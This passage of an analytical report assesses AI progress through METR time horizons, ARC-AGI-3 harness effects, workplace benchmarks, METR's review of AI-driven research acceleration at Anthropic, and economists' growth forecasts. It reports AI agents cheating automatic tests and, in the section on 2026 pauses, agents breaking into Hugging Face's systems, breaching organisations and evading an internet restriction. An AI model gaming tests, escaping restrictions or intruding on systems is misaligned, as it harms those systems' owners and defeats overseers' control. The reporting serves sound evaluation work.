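METR needed new tasks to measure the most recent models. In January, METR (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

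On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Faisal gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

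### What the horizon leaves out

An AI's time horizon can grow without its range of skills growing. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an AI could have a horizon of a year on these without being able to load a cutting machine. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, many of them from other fields, and found similar exponential trends but very different levels. In some fields, AI could replace people only on tasks that take people seconds or minutes. The levels are rough because many of the figures were extrapolated beyond the lengths of the tasks in the benchmarks. In work that mixes fields, the field with the shortest horizon may become the bottleneck.

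METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. A computer can score them automatically, they involve no other people or agents, and few can be ruined by a single mistake. METR acknowledges all of this, and found that AI did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

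His objections cast more doubt on the length of each model's horizon than on how fast horizons are growing. If experts who know a project well would need only half as long as METR's contractors, every model's horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is the same. The trend could still be misleading if progress is faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this is happening, and estimates that benchmark horizons are 33 to 41 times as long as those on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google.

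Even the benchmark result is uncertain because it depends on a small number of long tasks. Lee notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, which covers about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range, and their topics were public. A company that trained a model on those topics, even by accident, could have lengthened the model's horizon without improving it at much else.

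The result also depends on how METR scores cheating. An AI sometimes finds a way to pass the automatic test without doing the task. METR searches for such runs, and human reviewers decide how to score them. Suppose an AI passes 60 of 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, ten of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60 per cent if the cheats count as successes and 50 per cent if they count as failures. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, that drop would roughly halve the horizon. Counting cheats as failures is reasonable for anyone who wants the work done, but an AI that cheats may have been able to do the task honestly.

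### ARC-AGI-3 and the equipment around the model

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks much of the recent gain in horizons came from tools around the models, such as programs that run code and check results, rather than the models themselves. Engineers call the software that connects a model to its task a harness. It shows the model what is happening, carries out the model's commands and stores its notes.

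The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark gives unusually direct evidence about the breadth of AI's abilities. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and how to win. Scores depend partly on how many moves a player needs compared with people. The benchmark therefore measures something close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, the efficient learning of new skills. People can solve all the games, but the best AI model at the time of release scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July.

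On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9 per cent on a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the information available to it at any one time. The model was the same in both tests, so the harness accounts for the difference of 37 points.

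Much of Astra's ability to play unfamiliar games therefore depended on help keeping track of them. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that developers can use one strength to hide a weak memory, and good context management may be an example. But the harness can't explain all of the gain since March, because Astra's score on the Standard harness was still about 125 times the best score that month.

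The exception claim depends less on whether the ability is in the model or the harness than on how much human work each new use requires. If one harness works for thousands of kinds of task, OpenAI's engineers need to build it only once, and a customer can treat the whole package as the AI. If each kind of work needs its own harness, the people who build them are a scarce complement to AI, much as the engineers who redesigned factories were to electricity. ARC Prize could help distinguish these cases by running OpenAI's harness, unchanged, on new games that differ a lot from the current ones. Researchers could then try it on office work.

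ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The result is good evidence that AI can learn a small, self-contained game about as well as people can. Learning a job is different because a new employee has to learn over months, from colleagues who disagree, and often without being told whether she has succeeded.

### What a saturated benchmark proves

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which tests what models can do without writing out their reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. These high scores also made the curve used to estimate the time horizon less suitable, because the horizon can only be located if the model fails at some of the longer tasks.

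If the model hasn't seen the answers in training, saturation shows it can do tasks of that kind under the conditions of the test. Anyone who predicted that AI could never do those tasks was wrong. But saturation doesn't show how much further the ability goes, since a schoolchild and a professor of mathematics might both get full marks in an arithmetic test.

Saturated benchmarks are also not a fair sample of human work. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can score, because automatic scoring is cheap and consistent. AI developers prefer them too, because training a model on its own successful attempts works best when a computer can check them. The tasks that are easiest to test are therefore often the ones AI has had the best chance to learn.

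Models score much lower on a benchmark that is closer to office work. AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, simulates projects that last several weeks, each with thousands of files, including emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in only 3 per cent of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements. Weaker models missed whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that required combining several sources.

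The 3 per cent figure may understate the quality of the work. If each task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each requirement 84 per cent of the time, it would meet all 20 in only 3 per cent of tasks. An employer might still find such work very useful, but someone would have to find the missing details and might need to read many of the same files to do so.

### Novices in a laboratory

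Practical skill is a plausible bottleneck. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. Some could use mid-2025 AI models, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the work, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others.

If the groups were nearly equal in size, these percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. A rough calculation gives a range from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so AI might have almost doubled the success rate undetected. But it clearly did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers.

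The AI in this trial only gave advice, so the result doesn't show how well an AI would do with a robot. It also doesn't show why people failed. They may have lacked practiced manual skill, the AI may have given poor advice, or they may not have known what to ask. Newer models might do better on the last two problems. The models in the trial are more than a year old, and in that time the time horizon on software tasks has grown more than tenfold. Nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026.

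### Research without a known answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

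This suggests that the agents could do the engineering but lacked something else, probably judgement about what would make a convincing answer. But two cases are very few, and the original authors, who knew the questions best, also had their own ideas about how to answer them. It would help to know how often they would have rejected work from a capable human team that started with the same question.

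In its November update, METR included newer models and also tested judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, welcomed the more creative tests. He said he was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

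These tests are imperfect, because a design that METR's staff can't use today might be useful to someone else, and experts often reject one another's ideas too. Still, the update found the same weakness that Kirgis and colleagues did, in newer models and with different judges.

### How much improvement money can buy

Some research problems have a clear score but no known best answer, so they fall between METR's usual tasks and open-ended questions. In July, METR (2026) proposed comparing people and AI on such problems by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better choice only below that budget.

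METR estimated how much work went into improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most productive contributors, who estimated that six of their records had taken about 140 hours in total and reduced training time by 9.8 per cent. METR also asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each record, and settled on about 16 hours for each 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

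METR then let six AI models try to beat a record from March 2026. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments on 32 advanced chips. METR repeated the timing of the agents' solutions because random variation can make a change look faster than it is.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found no real improvements. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the record by about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 per cent. The expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. A person with $10,000 would have been expected to improve the record by about 4 per cent.

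The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate for human work, which METR considers very uncertain.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR probably made the agents look more expensive than they needed to be. Experiments made up about 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, because the agents had constant use of the chips and ran many tests. The estimate for humans left out their computing costs, which were modest. But a cheaper set-up would not necessarily change the break-even point much. If Opus 4.8 had found its 1.5 per cent for a fifth of the money and then found nothing more, a person would still have overtaken it at about the same budget.

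The agents' main problem was running out of good ideas. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, mostly by changing a few settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the two best models' ideas good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the other ideas worked only because they were fitted to the exact target. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5 for reorganising how the program loads its data, a change it proposed after analysing what was taking the time.

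METR compares AI agents' search for improvements to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples faster than a person, but a second agent of the same kind finds none left within reach. If the comparison is right, copies of one model would tend to miss the same improvements, so they could not fully replace a varied research staff.

People seemed to be short of ideas too. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and both said most of their time went into attempts that failed. Yet the human effort needed to cut training time by each further 1 per cent stayed about the same while the training time halved. In the model from the last section, this means β, the rate at which research gets harder, was close to zero. METR doubts it would stay there for long. If it did, and AI learned to find the kind of improvements people find, progress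 on this problem could become very fast.

The result is limited partly because the starting record already included some changes by AI, so some of the easy improvements had been made before the test began. METR also tested agents working alone, and people who use AI as an assistant might achieve more than agents or people working alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that the newest generation of models could change the result. The test took place before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

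### Skill, judgement or reliability

Each of these studies tested AI at a different kind of work, so one explanation does not fit them all.

| Study | Models | What went well | Likely reason for the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | Mid-2025 | No clear benefit | Manual skill, or advice that novices couldn't use |
| Research questions | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | All of the engineering | Judgement |
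| NanoGPT contest | Six models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Small, cheap improvements | Too few original ideas, with some unreliable results |
| AA-Briefcase | Models up to Claude Fable 5 | Most obvious requirements | Reliability across many sources |
| METR's judgement tasks | Models tested for the November update | Progress on checkable tasks | Judgement |

Of the bottlenecks, reliability seems the most likely to improve with ordinary progress, since the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with 80 per cent success has grown about as fast as the length they can complete with 50 per cent success. Firms can also improve reliability somewhat by paying for a second AI to check the first, at least where mistakes are easy to recognise.

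Judgement is harder to predict. Developers can't easily train a model to choose good research questions, because it may take years to find out which questions were good. But the evidence so far covers only a few tasks, and AI has overcome some weaknesses that looked just as serious. For example, AI scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 six months before Astra's result. Its results in mathematics show that it can sometimes find original ideas when a computer can check them.

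The evidence on physical skill is the weakest in either direction. In the only trial, people did the handling and old models advised them, so it can't show whether robots will be able to do such work, or how soon.

### Trials that could detect a change

A single poor result shows that a bottleneck exists now. To find out whether it is easing, researchers need to repeat the trial with each new generation of models, using the same tasks and standard of success. They also need to record how many hours of human help each completed task required.

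Researchers could add a group of novices who can call an experienced scientist to the laboratory trial. If these novices also failed, the main obstacle would be manual skill, and better AI advice would not help much. If they succeeded where the AI group failed, the obstacle would be the advice, which newer models might improve. The trial would need several times as many people, or easier tasks, so that more than a handful could succeed.

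Judges could compare open-ended research done by AI alone, by people alone and by people working with AI, without knowing which was which. They would need to assess many projects. If people working with AI did no better than AI alone, human input would no longer be a bottleneck for that kind of research.

In the NanoGPT contest, the agents' gains currently flatten out sooner than people's, so the two curves cross and METR can calculate an expenditure horizon. If an agent kept finding improvements at least as cheaply as people do at every budget, the curves would never cross and METR could not calculate a horizon. METR notes that if this happened across all of the research behind leading AI models, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

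## What records from inside AI companies show

If AI can escape the limits of past technologies, the companies that build it should benefit first, because most of their work happens on computers and they can use a new model months before anyone else. If these companies gained nothing from their own AI, that would be strong evidence against the claim that AI is an exception. A large gain would be weaker evidence about what other employers could expect.

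Until late 2026, the evidence came mostly from the companies themselves. Then METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It published the results on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

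The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The records included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much benchmark progress in a year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

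METR also drew on non-public evidence. It judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and some of its team disagreed with the estimate. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that they read their expectations into ambiguous data.

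The self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe would require more than a doubled pace. After a single doubling in speed, a graph of scores would bend once into a steeper straight line, whereas the line would keep getting steeper if AI kept speeding up its own development. Brinsa reports that the newest models made a lasting change look more likely than a one-time jump, but a year of data is too short to show whether the pace has settled or is still increasing.

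### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

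In the podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. This argument is stronger for a breakthrough than for hiring, since new researchers keep working after the year they join.

According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This could be consistent with METR's account, because a company can increase its training compute at the usual rate while spending much more on staff, experiments and running AI agents. Some of that money pays for the help that METR attributes to AI, so the two explanations may overlap.

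The 80 per cent figure is also easy to misread, because AI's effect on the pace of progress depends on the size of the total increase. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the same share means AI multiplies the pace by about 1.2.

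These differences matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

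Cotra may be right, but METR's figure isn't enough to show it. METR compared the past year with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic progressed unevenly in that period, comparing the past year with the fastest sustained rate would give a smaller speed-up.

Anthropic had described the speed-up more cautiously in August. In its public risk report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. Brinsa reports that, by METR's calculation, one indicator in that version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees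 that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, gave lower figures than METR did. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times, so it did not report a sustained doubling. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

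| Estimate | Speed-up | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Below 2 | The company's judgement of its own research |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's models |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones |
| METR, benchmark index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones |
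| METR, same method with other companies' models | 1.4 | Models from all developers |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks |

### Weaknesses in the estimate

Anthropic was entitled to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm the company commercially and give other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised that Anthropic would release a report with its own analysis in the following weeks.

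METR could state that the redactions mattered, and it kept control of its conclusions. But Anthropic denied a few requests for data and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong, but it is a good reason for a second team to repeat the work.

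Even the published part is very uncertain. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The baseline may also have been unusually slow. Suppose Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If Anthropic had fallen behind in the earlier period and would normally have gained 14 points a year, the speed-up would be only about 1.4 times. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. METR's lower estimate for all developers fits this explanation, but it also fits METR's suggestion that Anthropic trains its models less closely to benchmarks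 than other companies do.

The index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, so it could rise twice as fast even if AI's judgement about open-ended research improved no faster than before. METR also warns that models are close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks.

METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, which may be its most important finding for the exception claim. It considered algorithms, data, and computing power for training and for experiments. An evaluator with this much access might have expected to find signs if research were getting harder fast enough to cancel the help from AI, or if experiments were short of chips. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in the conclusion. Outsiders can't judge the finding because Anthropic redacted the details.

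### Staff polls and lines of code

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

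A 12-fold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55 per cent of the work that sets the company's pace 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would progress about twice as fast. Even if that 55 per cent took no time, the company would progress only about 2.2 times as fast. The other 45 per cent might include waiting for training runs, deciding what to try next, and settling disagreements about what a result means.

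Earlier surveys had similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected to the small sample, the wording of the questions and the counting of a missing answer as a "no". When Anthropic later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* exactly what people had been asked and how long they had spent answering.

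The amount of code a company produces is easier to measure than its productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, which is generous because AI can easily produce long code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. At other firms, large increases in coding have led to much smaller increases in finished software.

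### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure who directs the company's AI research and development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads". Anthropic acknowledged in the post that it used its own models to rate the work.

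The rise is striking, but a share of 26 per cent could not by itself double the company's pace. If that work became instant and the rest took as long as before, output could rise by at most 35 per cent. Most of a doubling would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead. Staff likewise told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. They also described "signs of life" in more autonomous work, but METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

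A rising share also doesn't necessarily mean that Claude is replacing people. If a team that used to run 100 experiments a month still runs those 100 and lets Claude lead 35 extra ones, Claude leads 26 per cent of the total, though no one has handed over any work. The extra experiments speed up research if they are useful, but if people would have skipped most of them for good reason, research hardly changes even though the index rises.

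A stronger version of the index would compare how much the work led by Claude and the work led by people contributed to the finished model, and would count the hours people spent supervising. If Claude led half of the research by value and supervision took almost no time, the claim that general AI is an exception to the limits of past technologies would look much stronger.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

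OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which could complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

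How much this matters depends on how long people spent helping. A researcher who spends 20 minutes on a job that would otherwise take her six hours can supervise up to 18 such jobs in the time one used to take. If she spends three hours on each, she can supervise only two. Her time on failed jobs also counts, but a figure for successful jobs leaves it out.

Naam's estimate of the gap between benchmarks and real work relies on data from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI published its agents' monthly success rates on internal tasks of different lengths from January to July, then extended the series in November. Google published a similar chart covering only one period when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model. By Naam's reading, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks would put the OpenAI figure at about nine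 hours.

Naam raised OpenAI's figure because researchers sometimes give an AI ambiguous or impossible tasks, or tools that don't work. The resulting failures can greatly shorten an 80 per cent horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes on METR's tasks, but if 15 per cent of those tasks had been impossible whatever their length, the same fitted curve would give a horizon of about two and a half minutes. Naam says that different adjustments would not change his overall conclusions much.

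The gap also looks less extreme as a success rate. If OpenAI's results followed a curve shaped like Claude Opus 4.5's, an AI with a horizon 33 times as long would complete 97 per cent of 16-minute tasks rather than 80 per cent. An AI that fails 20 per cent of tasks needs much more supervision than one that fails 3 per cent, but both could be useful to a researcher who checks the results.

Naam's point about growth is harder to answer. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This may be because staff give better models harder work, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks. A nine-minute task in October may be one that nobody would have trusted an AI with in January. OpenAI could test this by having its newest model redo a sample of the January tasks. If success on those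 tasks had risen quickly, harder assignments would explain most of the slow growth; if not, Naam's case would be much stronger.

Naam's evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, because the data come from different companies and people can work much faster even with an assistant that often needs correcting. He reasonably complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Without such data, it is hard to know whether AI is more reliable on real work at Anthropic or the company progresses quickly despite the same failures.

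### Delegation and progress

In a September 2026 note, Narayanan argued that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating a process, and that neither necessarily speeds up progress. A research team might hand all its programming to AI and still have to decide which experiments to run, wait for the results and agree on what they mean. The share of code written by AI could then approach 100 per cent with little effect on how soon the next model is ready.

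This is a good objection to the automation index and to counts of merged code, but METR also measured progress itself. If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast and AI is the main cause, delegation has already sped up progress without the process being automatic, at least on tasks that are easy to check. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the work.

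Narayanan's distinction still matters because a doubled pace might level off while people still do part of the research. A self-reinforcing acceleration would require each generation of AI to take over more of the remaining steps, and r, the returns to research, to stay above 1. Staff at Anthropic expect AI to soon make larger contributions on its own. If they are right, people should spend fewer hours on each new model even as the models improve.

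### The pauses of 2026

AI companies also slowed some of their work in 2026, mostly because of what their systems had done. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, reported on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

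In September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. The company announced a wider pause on training, testing and running its most capable models with tools, Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses had no visible effect on METR's estimate for Anthropic. The company finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, and its scores over the whole year still rose 1.9 times as fast as before. But the estimate is too rough to detect a short pause. Stopping all progress for three weeks would have lowered a rate of 2.0 to about 1.9. Anthropic paused only some of its training, so the real effect was probably smaller.

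The effect at OpenAI is even less clear. Naam's slow period, from June to October, includes both of the company's training pauses, which might explain some of the slow growth he found. Comparing OpenAI's monthly figures with the exact dates when each type of training stopped and restarted would help, though a pause might not affect the models people were using until months later.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including new models ten days before its shares began trading. It accepts that Anthropic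 probably did delay something, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Its staff can presumably keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the company would lose only the new model's advantage over the old one. If the new model made research 20 per cent faster, the wait would set progress back by less than three days. A larger improvement between models would mean a longer delay.

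Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February to June, and Amodei says the delay probably erased much of the company's lead of several months over its competitors. But delaying a model's release would slow AI research less if staff could use the model in the meantime to help build the next one.

Pauses of a few weeks are small compared with the speed-up that METR estimated. A company that progresses twice as fast as before would have to stop for half of every year to return to its old pace. It would also have to persuade its competitors to pause or give up its lead. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Companies could still do research with their older models during the wait, so the slowdown would depend on how much better each new model was.

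## What experts and forecasters expect

The survey most relevant to the claim that general AI can escape the limits of past technologies asked people to assume that AI becomes very capable, then forecast the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s, even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year in the five years to 2025.

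### A survey that assumes capable AI

The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. They took eight hours on average to respond. The institute had invited 4,866 experts and used the answers of 121, so those who took part may be unusually interested in the subject. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference.

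In the survey's "rapid" scenario for the end of 2030, AI researchers can finish years of work in months or days, and no freelance software engineer can outperform AI. AI agents can run a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can clean and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, and do the full range of tasks in advanced factories. An ability counts only if the AI costs no more than a professional's salary and is at least as reliable as a professional. The scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

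| Group | Average chance of the rapid scenario | Growth in 2045–49, as they expect it | Growth in 2045–49, if the scenario happens (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) |

In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the economy to be about 25 per cent bigger in 2050 than they otherwise forecast. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 per cent, with AI causing roughly half of the fall. But no group's median growth forecast came near the 30 per cent that Davidson calls explosive, though a quarter of the AI experts forecast 10 per cent or more.

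Economists most often explained such modest growth by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, and cited electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

### Why the answer is hard to square with standard models

Cunningham thinks the rapid scenario is close to his own definition of AGI, and AI would have another 20 years to improve after 2030. Yet economists expected growth to be only about 1.5 percentage points higher in that scenario than in one where AI progresses slowly.

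In the standard formula he uses, 1 per cent more labour raises output by two-thirds of a per cent, so an extra 1.5 points of growth needs the labour supply to grow about 2.25 per cent a year faster. For an American workforce of 165 million, that is fewer than four million extra workers in the first year, compared with the 100 million at the start of Cunningham's calculation.

Some people have told Cunningham that their forecasts were moderate because AGI could either raise output or wreck it. He replies that their pessimistic forecasts should then be much lower in the rapid scenario than overall, and they aren't. The economists' pessimistic (10th percentile) forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 1.0 per cent in the rapid scenario and 0.4 per cent overall. The AI experts and the public also gave higher figures for the rapid scenario, and the superforecasters gave the same figure for both,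 so fear of disaster does little to explain the moderate forecasts.

Respondents may have imagined something weaker than the scenario describes. Karger and colleagues found that those who departed from the scenario mostly assumed that robots would improve more slowly. Over 25 years, the extra growth the economists expect would make the economy about 40 per cent larger than in the slow scenario, which is within the range that the "weak links" model gives for brilliant software without capable robots. The scenario also refers to "most" tasks, while Cunningham's definition covers "every" task.

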